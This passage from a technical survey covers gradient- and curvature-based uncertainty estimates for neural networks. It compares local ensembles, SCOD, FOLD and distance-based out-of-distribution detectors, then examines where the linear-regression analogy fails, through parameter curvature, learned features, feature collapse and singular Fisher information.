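where $s_j$ is now the eigenvalue of $H$. The factor $\lambda/(s_j+\lambda)$ is close to 0 in steep directions and close to 1 in flat ones, so local ensembles replace a gradual cut-off with a sharp one. Take the earlier network with weights $w$, $v_1$ and $v_2$, with $H=G$. For $m=1$, the local-ensemble score is 0 at the training input and 1 at the test input $(1,1)$. The squared norms times $\lambda=0.01$ are 0.01 and 1.01.

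The local ensembles score doesn't include the noise variance or the number of examples, and $\epsilon$ is arbitrary. The score can therefore rank inputs but can't give a confidence width.

To check the approximation against real ensembles, Madras and colleagues trained twenty networks on each of four data sets, changing only the random seed. At each test input, they compared the score, averaged over the twenty networks, with the standard deviation of the networks' predictions. The correlation was 0.87 for wine quality, 0.76 for both house prices and abalone, and 0.50 for diabetes, whose data they judged to be much noisier. Because of the averaging, these correlations don't measure how well the score from one network would track the ensemble's spread, which is the relevant case for anyone who wants to avoid training twenty.

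Networks in an ensemble can also make similar predictions where there are no training data. Twenty small networks learned a noisy sine wave from inputs between $-1$ and 0 and between 1 and 2. Their predictions differed most beyond the outer edges of the data and much less in the gap from 0 to 1. The score from one of these networks had an AUROC above 0.9 for test inputs between $-3$ and 4, with only two eigenvectors removed. But the gap makes up only a fifth of the unfamiliar range, so the score could reach this AUROC without reliably detecting inputs in the gap.

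### Blind spots and misleading cues

In another experiment, Madras and colleagues deliberately added redundant columns to each of the four data sets. Each new column was a weighted average of two existing ones, so the training labels couldn't determine how to divide the weight between it and its sources. For some test inputs, they drew the new columns separately, so each value was ordinary by itself but the relation between the columns no longer held. The height and arm-span example had the same structure, with a correlation of 0.9.

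Local ensembles detected the broken relation better than distance to the nearest training example did, whether that distance was measured on raw inputs, all hidden activations or last-layer activations. The advantage held for every number of added columns and largely survived added noise. However, Euclidean distance is a weak baseline here because it ignores correlations. The comparison omitted the norm from linear regression, $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$, which responds directly to a broken linear relation and needs no neural network.

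A harder experiment used photographs of celebrities with attributes such as "male", "attractive", "eyeglasses" and "wearing hat". The networks learned to predict one of the first two, the label, from training photographs in which it always agreed with one of the last two, the cue. Their error rates were 1% to 6% on new photographs where label and cue agreed, and 90% to 98% where they disagreed, so the networks had mostly learned the cue. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the photographs where label and cue disagreed:

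| Score | Male, eyeglasses | Male, hat | Attractive, eyeglasses | Attractive, hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local ensembles, prediction gradient | 0.364 | 0.544 | 0.519 | 0.582 |
| Local ensembles, loss gradient | 0.770 | 0.684 | 0.454 | 0.456 |
| One minus the highest class probability | 0.738 | 0.677 | 0.461 | 0.433 |
| Nearest neighbour, pixels | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.521 | 0.547 |
| Nearest neighbour, all activations | 0.584 | 0.578 | 0.503 | 0.533 |

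Each version of local ensembles is worse than chance on at least one pairing, and a user could not know in advance which version to choose. In the third column, comparing pixels gives the best result, which is barely above chance.

The loss gradient depends on the true label, which is unknown for a new photograph. Madras and colleagues therefore compute the score for both possible labels and take the smaller score. With two classes, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is $p-y$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $y$ is 0 or 1. The smaller of its two magnitudes is one minus the highest class probability. So the loss version is the projected length of the logit's gradient multiplied by the third score in the table, which explains why the two rise and fall together.

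Incomplete training may explain some of the failures. Local ensembles did not significantly beat the other scores in the two middle columns. In those columns, the Hessian had larger negative eigenvalues relative to its positive ones, a sign that the networks were further from a minimum.

### A Fisher-based score and its sketch

Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, keep the inverse matrix but use the Fisher information instead of the Hessian. Their score, SCOD, is the expected change in the network's output distribution when the weights vary at random according to the Laplace approximation. They measure the change by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Up to a constant factor, the second-order approximation is

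$$\operatorname{Unc}(x)=\operatorname{Tr}(F_x\,C),\qquad C=\frac12\Bigl(nF+\frac{1}{2\tau^2}I\Bigr)^{-1},$$

where $F_x$ is the Fisher information at the test input alone, $F$ is its average over the $n$ training inputs, and $\tau$ is the prior standard deviation of each weight. For regression with one output and unit noise variance, $F_x=g(x)g(x)^\top$, so the score is proportional to a squared inverse-curvature norm. With two classes there is an extra factor of $p(1-p)$, which gives confident predictions low scores.

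Writing $u_j$ and $s_j$ for the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $F$ gives a more practical form:

$$\operatorname{Unc}(x)=\tau^2\Bigl[\operatorname{Tr}F_x-\sum_j\frac{s_j}{s_j+\delta}\;u_j^\top F_x\,u_j\Bigr],\qquad \delta=\frac{1}{2n\tau^2}.$$

The trace measures how sensitive the output at $x$ is to the weights overall. The sum subtracts the sensitivity along directions that the training data determine. Sharma and colleagues set $\tau=1$, so with 5,000 examples $\delta$ is 0.0001. The leading eigenvalues are usually much larger than that, so SCOD removes the corresponding directions almost completely, as local ensembles do. This explains why changing $\tau$ had little effect on the ranking unless $\tau$ was very small.

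The difficult step is finding the leading eigenvectors of a $p\times p$ matrix. SCOD uses a sketch, which is a pair of much smaller matrices,

$$Y=F\,\Omega^\top,\qquad W=\Psi F,$$

where $\Omega$ and $\Psi$ are random matrices with $p$ columns each and only $T$ rows between them. Because $F$ is an average over examples, the algorithm can compute each example's contribution from its gradients and add it to running totals. It needs one pass through the data and never forms $F$. The random combinations of columns in $Y$ are very likely to capture the dominant directions of $F$, and the algorithm recovers the top $k$ eigenvectors from $Y$ and $W$. A rule from the theory of sketching recommends $T\ge 6k+4$.

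For a network of 11.2 million weights, Sharma and colleagues used $T=46$ and $k=7$. With these settings, the sketch takes about 2 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, and processing 30,000 images took less than half an hour. Discarding the other eigenvectors can only raise the score, so any resulting error makes the method more cautious.

They tested SCOD on six problems. The three regression problems were:

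- scoring the quality of red wines, with white wines as the unfamiliar inputs;
- estimating the rotation of a handwritten 2, with unseen angles and other digits as the unfamiliar inputs;
- estimating an aircraft's position on a runway from a wing camera, after training on simulated clear mornings, with cloudy weather and later hours as the unfamiliar inputs.

Two classification problems used handwritten digits, either 0 and 1 or 0 to 4, with the remaining digits and pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. The last used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with images from another collection, TinyImageNet, as the unfamiliar inputs. The table gives the AUROC:

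| Problem | SCOD | SCOD, later layers only | Ensemble of five | Local ensembles | Laplace, Kronecker factors | Output alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.966 | 0.963 | 0.870 | 0.933 | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Rotated 2 | 0.909 | 0.952 | 0.788 | 0.677 | 0.779 | 0.500 |
| Runway | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.842 | 0.994 | 0.500 |
| Digits 0 and 1 | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.982 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.972 |
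| Digits 0 to 4 | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.965 | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.908 | 0.932 | not tested | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.922 |

SCOD clearly beats the deep ensemble on two problems and comes within 0.005 of it on the other three. It also takes 18 milliseconds per runway image, compared with 31 for the ensemble, and doesn't require training extra networks. However, the ensembles were small, and a standard deviation estimated from five predictions is typically off by about 35%. That noise alone can make a ranking inaccurate.

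The gap between SCOD and local ensembles is harder to explain, since the two scores are so similar for regression. Sharma and colleagues suggest that local ensembles did worse because the Hessian was estimated on small random batches. But for the rotated digits they used the whole training set and 50 eigenvectors for both methods, and the AUROC was still 0.909 for SCOD and 0.677 for local ensembles.

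The choice of matrix may explain this result. Sharma and colleagues state that the Hessian and the Fisher information coincide for ReLU networks because the output has no second derivatives with respect to the weights. The earlier network $\theta_2\max(0,\theta_1x)$ is a counterexample because its output contains the product of two weights. If the residual term of $H$ contributes large eigenvalues, local ensembles may remove directions that the data don't determine.

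### Quantities computed from predictions

Often the prediction is only an ingredient in the number someone wants. Schmitt and colleagues extend the norm to any quantity $u(z;\theta)$ that depends smoothly on the same parameters, such as a turbine's power output computed from a wind forecast. The parameter uncertainty comes from training $f$, so its covariance $C$ stays the same. Only the gradient changes:

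$$\operatorname{Var}\bigl(u(z;\hat\theta)\bigr)\approx\nabla_\theta u(z;\hat\theta)^\top\,C\,\nabla_\theta u(z;\hat\theta).$$

Applying the norm to the gradient of the difference between two predictions accounts for correlations between their errors. In the height and arm-span example, the predictions at $(2,0)$ and $(1,-1)$ have standard errors of 0.46 and 0.45. The gradient of their difference is $(2,0)-(1,-1)=(1,1)$, a direction that the data cover well, so the difference has a standard error of only 0.10. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.64.

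The quantity need not have an explicit formula. If an iterative algorithm ends at a value $w^*$ that solves an equation $Q(w;\theta)=0$, the implicit function theorem gives its derivative as

$$-\bigl(\nabla_w Q\bigr)^{-1}\nabla_\theta Q,$$

evaluated at the solution. Schmitt and colleagues used the same approach for the eigenvalues that describe the stability of a small structure of masses and springs, with eleven uncertain parameters, and obtained reasonable estimates.

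Their main test uses GraphCast, a neural network that predicts the world's weather six hours ahead and runs repeatedly to forecast further ahead. They retrained a smaller version on a coarser grid, along with a convolutional network for comparison. The quantities they studied included rainfall, the cube of the wind speed and the highest temperature in an area, at six capital cities and up to five days ahead. They trained on weather from 1979 to 2013, adjusted the methods on 2014 to 2017, and evaluated them on 2018 to 2021.

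With a diagonal empirical Fisher matrix, the gradient method gave estimates similar in quality to those from an ensemble of ten retrained networks, although the ensemble scored best on average. The gradient method needed only one gradient computation per quantity, and rescaling each layer's contribution to suit the validation data improved it. Schmitt and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network several times with random units switched off, but GraphCast is not trained with dropout, so that comparison is less informative for that model.

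These tests compared the estimated uncertainty with the forecast error. The first measure was the correlation between the predicted standard deviation and the absolute error. The second was how quickly the average error falls as the most uncertain forecasts are discarded. The third was the likelihood of the observed weather after fitting a variance of the form $\alpha+\beta\nu$, where $\nu$ is the estimated variance. Since $\beta$ corrects any error in the overall scale, a variance ten times too small would score equally well. The held-out years also contained ordinary weather, not a selection of unusual events.

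The results of these experiments, and of those with local ensembles and SCOD, do not include how often intervals at unfamiliar inputs contain the true value. The coverage comparisons with the bootstrap described earlier are mostly for inputs from the training distribution.

### Curvature at the test input itself

More recently, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the curvature of the loss on the test inputs, rather than on the training data, for classifiers of small and large photographs. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian averaged 203 on familiar images, 1,228 on unfamiliar images of similar objects, and 3,417 on very different images, such as digits and textures. The order was the same for all four collections of images they tried.

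High curvature at a test input therefore goes with unfamiliarity, whereas high curvature of the training loss along a direction means that the data determine that direction well. The formula for SCOD accounts for both, because it contains the test input's own curvature $F_x$ and the inverse of the training curvature. The trace of $F_x$ alone, like the plain gradient length in the previous section, ignores which directions the training data determine.

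Even the trace takes too long to compute for a quick check on each image. FOLD, the detector that Park and colleagues propose, uses the curvature with respect to the last-layer activations instead. If $p_i$ is the predicted probability of class $i$ and $w_i$ is the vector of last-layer weights for that class, their score works out to

$$\sum_i p_i\,\|w_i-\bar w\|^2,\qquad \bar w=\sum_i p_i w_i.$$

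This is the spread of the class weight vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities. It is close to zero when one class has nearly all the probability. Long activation vectors push the probabilities towards 0 and 1, so FOLD first divides each activation vector by its length raised to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

The formula shows that FOLD is closer to a measure of how spread out the predicted probabilities are than to the inverse-curvature norm. If the class weight vectors were equally far apart, the score would be proportional to $1-\sum_i p_i^2$, which depends only on those probabilities. Park and colleagues tested essentially this simpler score, the curvature with respect to the logits. Its AUROC averaged 0.861 over the four collections, compared with 0.872 for the curvature with respect to the activations.

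They also prove that, in a simplified model with two classes, unfamiliar inputs score higher on average than familiar ones if they are, on average, no farther from the boundary between the classes. In the same model, unfamiliar inputs that lie farther from the boundary get lower scores than familiar ones.

### Comparison with distances and other activation-based scores

Most competing detectors work from the last-layer activations or the predicted probabilities. One computes the distance to the nearest training activations. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, weights the distance from the nearest class average by the inverse covariance of the activations. ReAct limits unusually large activations, and ASH removes many of the activations before the final layer. AutoFOLD is FOLD with an automatic choice of $\alpha$ that uses no unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUROC that Park and colleagues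 report, averaged over several sets of unfamiliar images:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.898 | 0.786 | 0.874 | 0.816 | 0.844 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.879 | 0.658 | 0.696 | 0.667 | 0.725 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.922 | 0.817 | 0.885 | 0.826 | 0.862 |
| ReAct | 0.893 | 0.805 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.863 |
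| ASH | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.893 | 0.887 | 0.838 |
| FOLD | 0.925 | 0.819 | 0.887 | 0.857 | 0.872 |
| FOLD with ReAct | 0.923 | 0.822 | 0.891 | 0.880 | 0.879 |
| AutoFOLD | 0.925 | 0.798 | 0.884 | 0.844 | 0.862 |

FOLD has a small lead on average when the user sets $\alpha$ by hand. With $\alpha$ chosen automatically, it performs about as well as nearest neighbours and ReAct. On ImageNet-1K, the largest of the four collections, ASH alone beats every version of FOLD in the table.

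Much of FOLD's advantage also comes from rescaling the activations. The same step raises the AUROC of the highest class probability from 0.898 to 0.920 on CIFAR-10, where FOLD reaches 0.925, and from 0.874 to 0.883 on ImageNet-200, where FOLD reaches 0.887.

The Mahalanobis distance is the method in the table most similar to the linear-regression norm, and it has the lowest average. A variant that subtracts the distance from the centre of the whole training set averages 0.855. So inverse-covariance weighting alone does not make a good detector, even with activations from a good classifier. Results for the other distances also depend on the network. On ImageNet-1K, nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.917 with the RegNet architecture and 0.729 with DenseNet.

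Park and colleagues' main results do not include SCOD, a Laplace approximation or a deep ensemble. Their main tables also omit Fisher-Rao sensitivity and GradPCA, two other 2026 detectors that they cite. The comparison therefore shows how one curvature score that takes little compute performs against scores based on activations, but not how the inverse-curvature norm would perform against them.

The older results suggest that how much SCOD helps depends on the kind of prediction. A regression network that outputs a single number gives no indication of its uncertainty, so SCOD adds a great deal. A classifier already outputs probabilities, and on CIFAR-10 their entropy (a measure of how evenly they are spread) had a higher AUROC than full SCOD, 0.922 against 0.908, and took 11 milliseconds per image instead of 141.

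Restricting SCOD to the later layers raised the AUROC to 0.932. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the flagged images are unfamiliar, was still lower for SCOD (0.905) than for the entropy (0.917). In regression, the most important comparison would be with distances between inputs or activations, but Sharma and colleagues did not test any.

### Unfamiliar to the network or to the experimenter

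A ranking test depends on which inputs the experimenter labels unfamiliar, and the network's training may give no basis for scoring them differently. In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues computed the sketch from five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and treated the other five as unfamiliar, although the network had learned all ten in training. Only the final-layer analysis separated the two groups to a useful degree. A high score for the other five classes would have correctly shown that they were missing from the sketch data, but it would have wrongly suggested that the network had not learned them.

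The celebrity photographs show the opposite mismatch. If a network has learned to classify everyone with glasses as male, its predictions for women with glasses need a warning, even though photographs of such women are not unusual.

Comparing degrees of unfamiliarity raises a similar difficulty. The benchmark that Park and colleagues use divides unfamiliar images into "near" and "far" groups. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it divides them by content, so a rise in curvature from near to far is informative. For ImageNet, it divides them by how hard they are for existing detectors to identify, so a rise partly reflects how the benchmark was built, since any score that resembles those detectors would tend to rise too.

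Schmitt and colleagues define "out of distribution" in terms of the network. If the gradients of the training losses average to zero, the squared norm with the inverse empirical Fisher matrix is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the test gradient and those training gradients. They conclude that the norm is large if and only if the input is out of distribution. This is true by definition if "out of distribution" means having an unusual gradient, but it doesn't show that the inputs with large errors are the ones with unusual gradients.

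In one experiment with SCOD, Sharma and colleagues classified inputs by the network's errors instead. They used runway images from a whole clear day, although the network had been trained only on morning images, and counted an image as unfamiliar if the error in the estimated position exceeded a threshold. An afternoon image with an error below the threshold therefore counted as familiar. SCOD separated the two groups almost perfectly, about as well as the deep ensemble and better than the other methods that work on an already trained network.

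## Where the linear analogy fails

In linear regression with the right features, the weighted norm gives the exact standard error of every prediction, however far the input is from the data. A neural network differs in that its predictions are nonlinear in the parameters, its features are learned during training, and its Fisher information matrix is usually not invertible. Each difference can make the width wrong by a large factor, and correcting for one rarely helps with another.

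### When the parameters can move too far

The exponential curve fitted earlier to 100 observations at $x=1$ had $\hat\theta=0.5$ with a standard error of 0.0061. The delta-method interval was almost exact at $x=2$, but the method fails at $x=100$. Applying the exponential to the values two standard errors either side of $\hat\theta$ gives an exact interval of 0.30 to 3.36 times the prediction, while linearisation gives $-0.21$ to 2.21 times. The linearised interval includes negative values, which the model can't produce, and leaves out more than a third of the exact interval.

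Moving $\theta$ by $\delta$ multiplies the prediction at $x=100$ by

$$e^{100\delta}=1+100\,\delta+\tfrac12(100\,\delta)^2+\dots$$

Linearisation drops every term after $100\,\delta$. At two standard errors, the quadratic term is 61% as large as the linear one, compared with about 1% at $x=2$.

Statisticians have measured this kind of non-linearity for a long time. *Is the Linear Threshold Good Enough?* (2026) mentions a numerical measure by Beale from 1960, and the standard ones come from Bates and Watts (1980). Put the model's predictions at the $n$ training inputs into one vector $\eta$. As the parameters vary, $\eta$ traces out a surface in $n$-dimensional space. Moving the parameters at constant speed in some direction gives $\eta$ a velocity $\dot\eta$ and an acceleration $\ddot\eta$, and the acceleration has a part $\ddot\eta^N$ perpendicular to the surface and a part $\ddot\eta^T$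 along it. The two curvatures are

$$K^N=\frac{\|\ddot\eta^N\|}{\|\dot\eta\|^2},\qquad K^T=\frac{\|\ddot\eta^T\|}{\|\dot\eta\|^2}.$$

The intrinsic curvature $K^N$ measures how the surface itself bends, and reparameterizing the model cannot remove it. The parameter-effects curvature $K^T$ measures how unevenly the parameters mark out positions on the surface. *The geometry of nonlinear least squares with applications to sloppy models* (2010) compares $K^T$ to the curvature of a coordinate mesh.

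Multiplying either curvature by $\hat\sigma\sqrt p$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the estimated noise level, makes it independent of units. Riazoshams (2014), in the documentation of a software package, gives the cut-off as $1/\sqrt F$, where $F$ is the 95% point of the $F$-distribution with $p$ and $n-p$ degrees of freedom. Above that value, linearised intervals are doubtful. (Another package, in R Documentation's *Relative Curvature Measures for Non-Linear Regression*, mentions a threshold of 0.3.)

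Bates and Watts applied the measures to 24 published data sets and found that intrinsic curvature was smaller than parameter-effects curvature in every one. In a typical case, SAS's *Example 62.4 Affecting Curvature through Parameterization*, one of the three parameters has an estimate of 66.9 and a linearised 95% interval from $-20.9$ to 154.7, but the estimate is strongly skewed and has a bias of about 16%. The parameter-effects curvature is well above the cut-off and the intrinsic curvature is below it, so a different choice of parameters removes most of the problem. In such cases, *Nonlinear Regression Analysis* (2024) also recommends profile likelihood, which fixes one parameter at a series of trial values and refits the others each time, as in the constrained search described earlier.

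The exponential example passes this test easily, but its linearised interval still fails at $x=100$. Its intrinsic curvature is zero, and its scaled parameter-effects curvature is 0.006, against a cut-off of 0.50. Both curvatures are computed only at the training inputs, which are all at $x=1$. Using $\phi=e^\theta$ as the parameter makes the model exactly linear at $x=1$, so both curvatures become zero, but the linearised interval at $x=100$ doesn't change.

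Cook and Goldberg (1986), in *Curvatures for Parameter Subsets in Nonlinear Regression*, extended the curvature measures to check intervals for single parameters. This suggests a better test, in which the parameter is the prediction of interest. The scaled curvature is 0.60, above the cut-off, when the parameter is the curve's value at $x=100$, and 0.006 when it is the value at $x=2$.

The classical test doesn't work for a network with more parameters than examples, because its cut-off requires $n-p$ to be positive. If the training gradients are linearly independent, the surface locally fills the $n$-dimensional space, so the intrinsic curvature is zero. The parameter-effects curvature is infinite in any direction where $\dot\eta$ is zero and $\ddot\eta$ is not, such as the step $(2,-3)$ from $(2,3)$ in the two-parameter network.

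A direct check is still possible. Conjugate gradients already supply the vector $h=(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g(x)$, and the step

$$\pm\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt n}\;\frac{h}{\sqrt{g(x)^\top h}}$$

changes the linearised prediction by two standard errors. Running the actual network after that step shows whether its prediction changes by a similar amount. In the exponential example, this recovers the factors 0.30 and 3.36.

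Curvature also makes Bayesian and frequentist intervals differ. *Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?* (2011) considers estimating the distance $\rho$ from the origin to a point in the plane, whose coordinates we measure with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The noise tends to push the measured point outwards, so its squared distance averages $\rho^2+2$. With a flat prior, the posterior mean of the squared distance adds another 2 and averages $\rho^2+4$. With $n$ measurements, the average excess over $\rho^2$ falls to $4/n$, while the standard error of the squared distance is about $2\rho/\sqrt n$, so the excess measured in standard errors shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$.

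Riemannian versions of the Laplace approximation are designed to follow the curvature. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (David, 2025) replaces the Gaussian's ellipsoid with a tube. The algorithm repeatedly steps along the direction of least curvature and uses the loss gradient to return to the floor of the valley. It then draws parameter vectors from Gaussians across the valley and runs the full network with each. In the two-parameter network, such a tube would bend along the curve $\theta_1\theta_2=6$ instead of leaving it on a tangent. For an image classifier, David reports calibration at least as good as a deep ensemble's, with a fifth of the training compute.

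A large network has many directions of zero curvature, so the direction of least curvature isn't unique, and the tube follows only one of them. If moving in that direction doesn't change the prediction for any input, the tube adds nothing to the uncertainty.

### Features that depend on the labels

Confidence widths in linear regression are valid only if the features were chosen without looking at the labels. Suppose the true function is zero, and a model keeps whichever of 20 uncorrelated features fits the labels best. A 95% interval that treats the chosen feature as fixed contains the true coefficient, zero, only if all 20 standardised coefficients are below 1.96 in absolute value, which has probability $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. Splitting the data restores 95% coverage, because the coefficient is then estimated on data that played no part in choosing the feature.

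A network usually adjusts its features gradually rather than picking them from a list. Each training step moves the predictions according to the neural tangent kernel at the current parameters, and also changes the kernel. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori point out that the trained network resembles a kernel regression with the final gradients as features. The resemblance would be exact for a linear model whose features did not depend on the noise.

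The sandwich norm accounts for small changes in the features. It is derived by differentiating the trained parameters with respect to the labels, and the residual term of $H$ includes the effect of the changing gradients. Replacing $H$ with $G$ drops that effect. Neither version accounts for feature changes too large for a derivative to describe.

Features stay fixed in the limit of an infinitely wide network. Take one hidden layer of $m$ units with the scaling

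$$f(x;\theta)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m w_j\,a(v_jx).$$

To change the prediction by 1, each weight has to change by order $1/\sqrt m$, because $m$ such changes, each multiplied by $1/\sqrt m$, add up to order 1. Each feature $a(v_jx)$ therefore moves by only about $1/\sqrt m$, which goes to zero as $m$ grows. Without weight decay, training becomes linear regression on the gradients at the random initial weights, which is the fixed-feature case described earlier.

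A finite network can also reach quite different features from different starting weights. Consider

$$f(x)=a^3x_1+b^3x_2,$$

in which each coordinate passes through three layers that share a weight. Every training input is $(1,1)$ with label 1, and $\lambda=0.01$. There are two equally good minima, close to $(a,b)=(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Sharing the work equally, with $a=b=0.79$, fits the label too but has a larger penalty.

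The parameter gradient is $(3a^2x_1,\,3b^2x_2)$. At the minimum with $b=0$, it is zero for the test input $(0,1)$, so every version of the norm gives that input a width of zero, whatever the damping. The network predicts 0 for this input, but it would have predicted about 1 if training had reached the other minimum. The width would then have been the same as at a training input.

Training several networks from different starting points can reveal disagreement between minima. If there are two equally likely minima, five networks all reach the same one with probability 1/16. The ensemble captures the variance between the networks' predictions, and the norm captures the variance within each network, so one can combine them by adding the first variance to the average of the second.

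### Features the network never formed

The network with $b=0$ gives no warning at $(0,1)$ because it has stopped using $x_2$. The same thing can happen in a ReLU network when a hidden unit is inactive. Let

$$f(x)=w_1\max(0,v_1x_1)+w_2\max(0,v_2x_2+b),$$

and suppose that 100 training inputs are all $(1,0)$, while the true function is $x_1+3x_2$ and the noise has standard deviation 0.1. If $b$ is negative, the second unit is off at every training input. Its weights receive no gradient from the data, and weight decay gradually shrinks them to zero.

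After long training, $w_1$ and $v_1$ are close to 1 and the other three parameters are close to 0. The inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ then have the same activations and the same parameter gradient. With $\lambda=0.01$ and $H=G$, the squared norm is 0.995 at both inputs, which gives a 95% width of 0.02. The prediction at $(1,1)$ is 1, but the true value is 4.

If training had stopped earlier, with $w_2=v_2=1$ and $b=-0.5$, the second unit would still be off at the training inputs but would switch on at $(1,1)$. Its three weights would add 225 to the squared norm, and the 95% width would rise to 0.29. The true value of 4 would still be far outside the interval, but the larger norm would at least be a sign that the input is unusual. That sign would depend entirely on starting weights that never affected the output for any training example.

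Feature collapse occurs when a network gives unfamiliar inputs nearly the same activations as familiar ones. Ordinary training allows this because the loss doesn't reward a network for preserving differences that are irrelevant to the training labels. A classifier trained on cats and dogs might learn to detect pointed ears but none of the features that distinguish a cat from a fox. If a cat and a fox produce identical last-layer activations, they also have the same last-layer norm, Mahalanobis distance and any other score computed from those activations.

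The full gradient usually retains more information about the input than the last-layer activations do. The gradient with respect to a first-layer unit's weights is the input multiplied by the prediction's sensitivity to that unit. Two inputs with identical last-layer activations therefore tend to have different parameter gradients. In the ReLU example the gradients are the same because no active unit receives $x_2$.

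Distance-preserving training tries to prevent the collapse. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction $r(x)$ to its input, so $h(x)=x+r(x)$. If training limits the correction so that it stretches no distance by more than a factor $c<1$, then

$$(1-c)\,\|x-x'\|\;\le\;\|h(x)-h(x')\|\;\le\;(1+c)\,\|x-x'\| .$$

Different inputs must then have different activations. But the guarantee weakens with depth, and after ten layers with $c=0.5$ it covers only about a thousandth of the original distance. For images, the layers preserve distance between pixel values, which can be large for two photographs of the same object.

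### Far from the data and between them

ReLU networks are piecewise linear in their input. Along a ray $\alpha u$ from the origin, hidden units stop switching on or off once $\alpha$ is large enough. Beyond that point, the prediction and every entry of the parameter gradient change linearly with $\alpha$, so the width typically grows in proportion to the distance from the origin.

That rate of growth comes from the activation function, not from evidence about the true function. For the network $w\tanh(vx)$, the derivative with respect to $w$ approaches 1 and the derivative with respect to $v$ approaches 0 as $x$ grows, so the width levels off. If the true function is quadratic, the error eventually exceeds the width in both networks.

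In a ReLU classifier, linear growth makes the predicted probability approach 0 or 1 along almost any ray, however unfamiliar the inputs are. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a Gaussian approximation to the posterior limits this. Far out, the logit is approximately $\alpha s$ and its standard deviation is approximately $\alpha\tau_u$, where $\tau_u$ depends on the direction. Averaged over the Gaussian, the probability approaches

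$$\Phi(s/\tau_u),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The limit is below 1, but it can still be high: 0.84 for $s/\tau_u=1$ and 0.98 for $s/\tau_u=2$. To bring it down to 0.5, the standard deviation must grow faster than the logit. The same three researchers later achieved this by adding infinitely many further ReLU features.

A ReLU network can be more uncertain inside a gap between two groups of training inputs than at the gap's edges only if some of its hidden units switch on or off within the gap. If none switch between two inputs, the parameter gradient at their midpoint is exactly the average of their two gradients, so the weighted norm there can't exceed the average of the norms at the two inputs.

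Approximations to the matrix can remove this "in-between" uncertainty even where the units do switch. Take a last layer with the features $\max(0,x+1)$, $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,x-1)$, and put half the training inputs at $-1$ and half at 1. With $\lambda=0.01$, the squared norms are:

| Input | Exact | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 20.3 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.99 | 3.95 |

The exact matrix gives the midpoint by far the largest value, while the diagonal one gives it a smaller value than the cluster at 1. The diagonal matrix fails in this way for any last layer of ReLU features of a one-dimensional input. With a diagonal matrix, the squared norm is a sum of squared features with positive weights. Each squared feature is a convex function of the input, so the sum is also convex and cannot peak between the clusters.

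Mean-field variational inference fits a Gaussian with independent parameters. For a linear model, it gives exactly these diagonal variances. Foong and colleagues (2019) found that its intervals were too narrow between separated groups of observations, and that the linearised Laplace approximation did much better in small networks.

### When the Fisher information has no inverse

Damping makes the Fisher information invertible, but it doesn't make the theorem of asymptotic normality apply, and that theorem was the justification for using the Fisher information. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet explained to Filan that the theorem requires different parameters to give different models, and any small change in the parameters to change the model to first order. Neural networks violate both conditions.

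The rescaling of ReLU units described earlier is enough to violate them, but Murfet considers such symmetries less interesting because they are the same everywhere. The more serious problem is that additional directions become flat at particular parameter values.

Suppose a one-parameter model predicts $\theta^2$ at the training input and $\theta$ at the test input, and the true value is $\theta=0$. The Fisher information at the truth is zero, because $\theta^2$ is flat there. If the labels average $\bar Y>0$, then $\hat\theta=\pm\sqrt{\bar Y}$. With $\sigma=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, a typical positive $\bar Y$ is 0.01, so the error at the test input is about 0.1, ten times the usual $1/\sqrt n$. The error shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$.

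The delta method gives $\hat\theta$ a standard error of $\sigma/(2|\hat\theta|\sqrt n)$. The resulting 95% interval contains the true value when $\bar Y$ is below 0.98 standard errors, which happens in 84% of repetitions at every sample size. These include the repetitions where $\bar Y$ is negative, because the fit is then $\hat\theta=0$, which is correct.

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning without assuming the two conditions. It replaces the number of parameters with the learning coefficient $\kappa$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of the set of parameters whose expected loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^\kappa$. For an ordinary minimum, where the loss is a sum of $p$ squares, $\kappa=p/2$. If the loss depends on only eight of ten parameters, $\kappa=4$. In the example above, the loss is proportional to $\theta^4$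 and $\kappa=1/4$.

The expected excess loss of the Bayesian prediction on a new example is then

$$\frac{\kappa}{n}-\frac{m-1}{n\ln n}+\dots,$$

where $m$ is a positive integer, the multiplicity, which equals 1 in the ordinary case. A flatter minimum has a smaller $\kappa$ and so a smaller excess loss. But this result averages over inputs like the training data. In the example, the excess loss is half that of an ordinary one-parameter model, while the error at the test input shrinks much more slowly.

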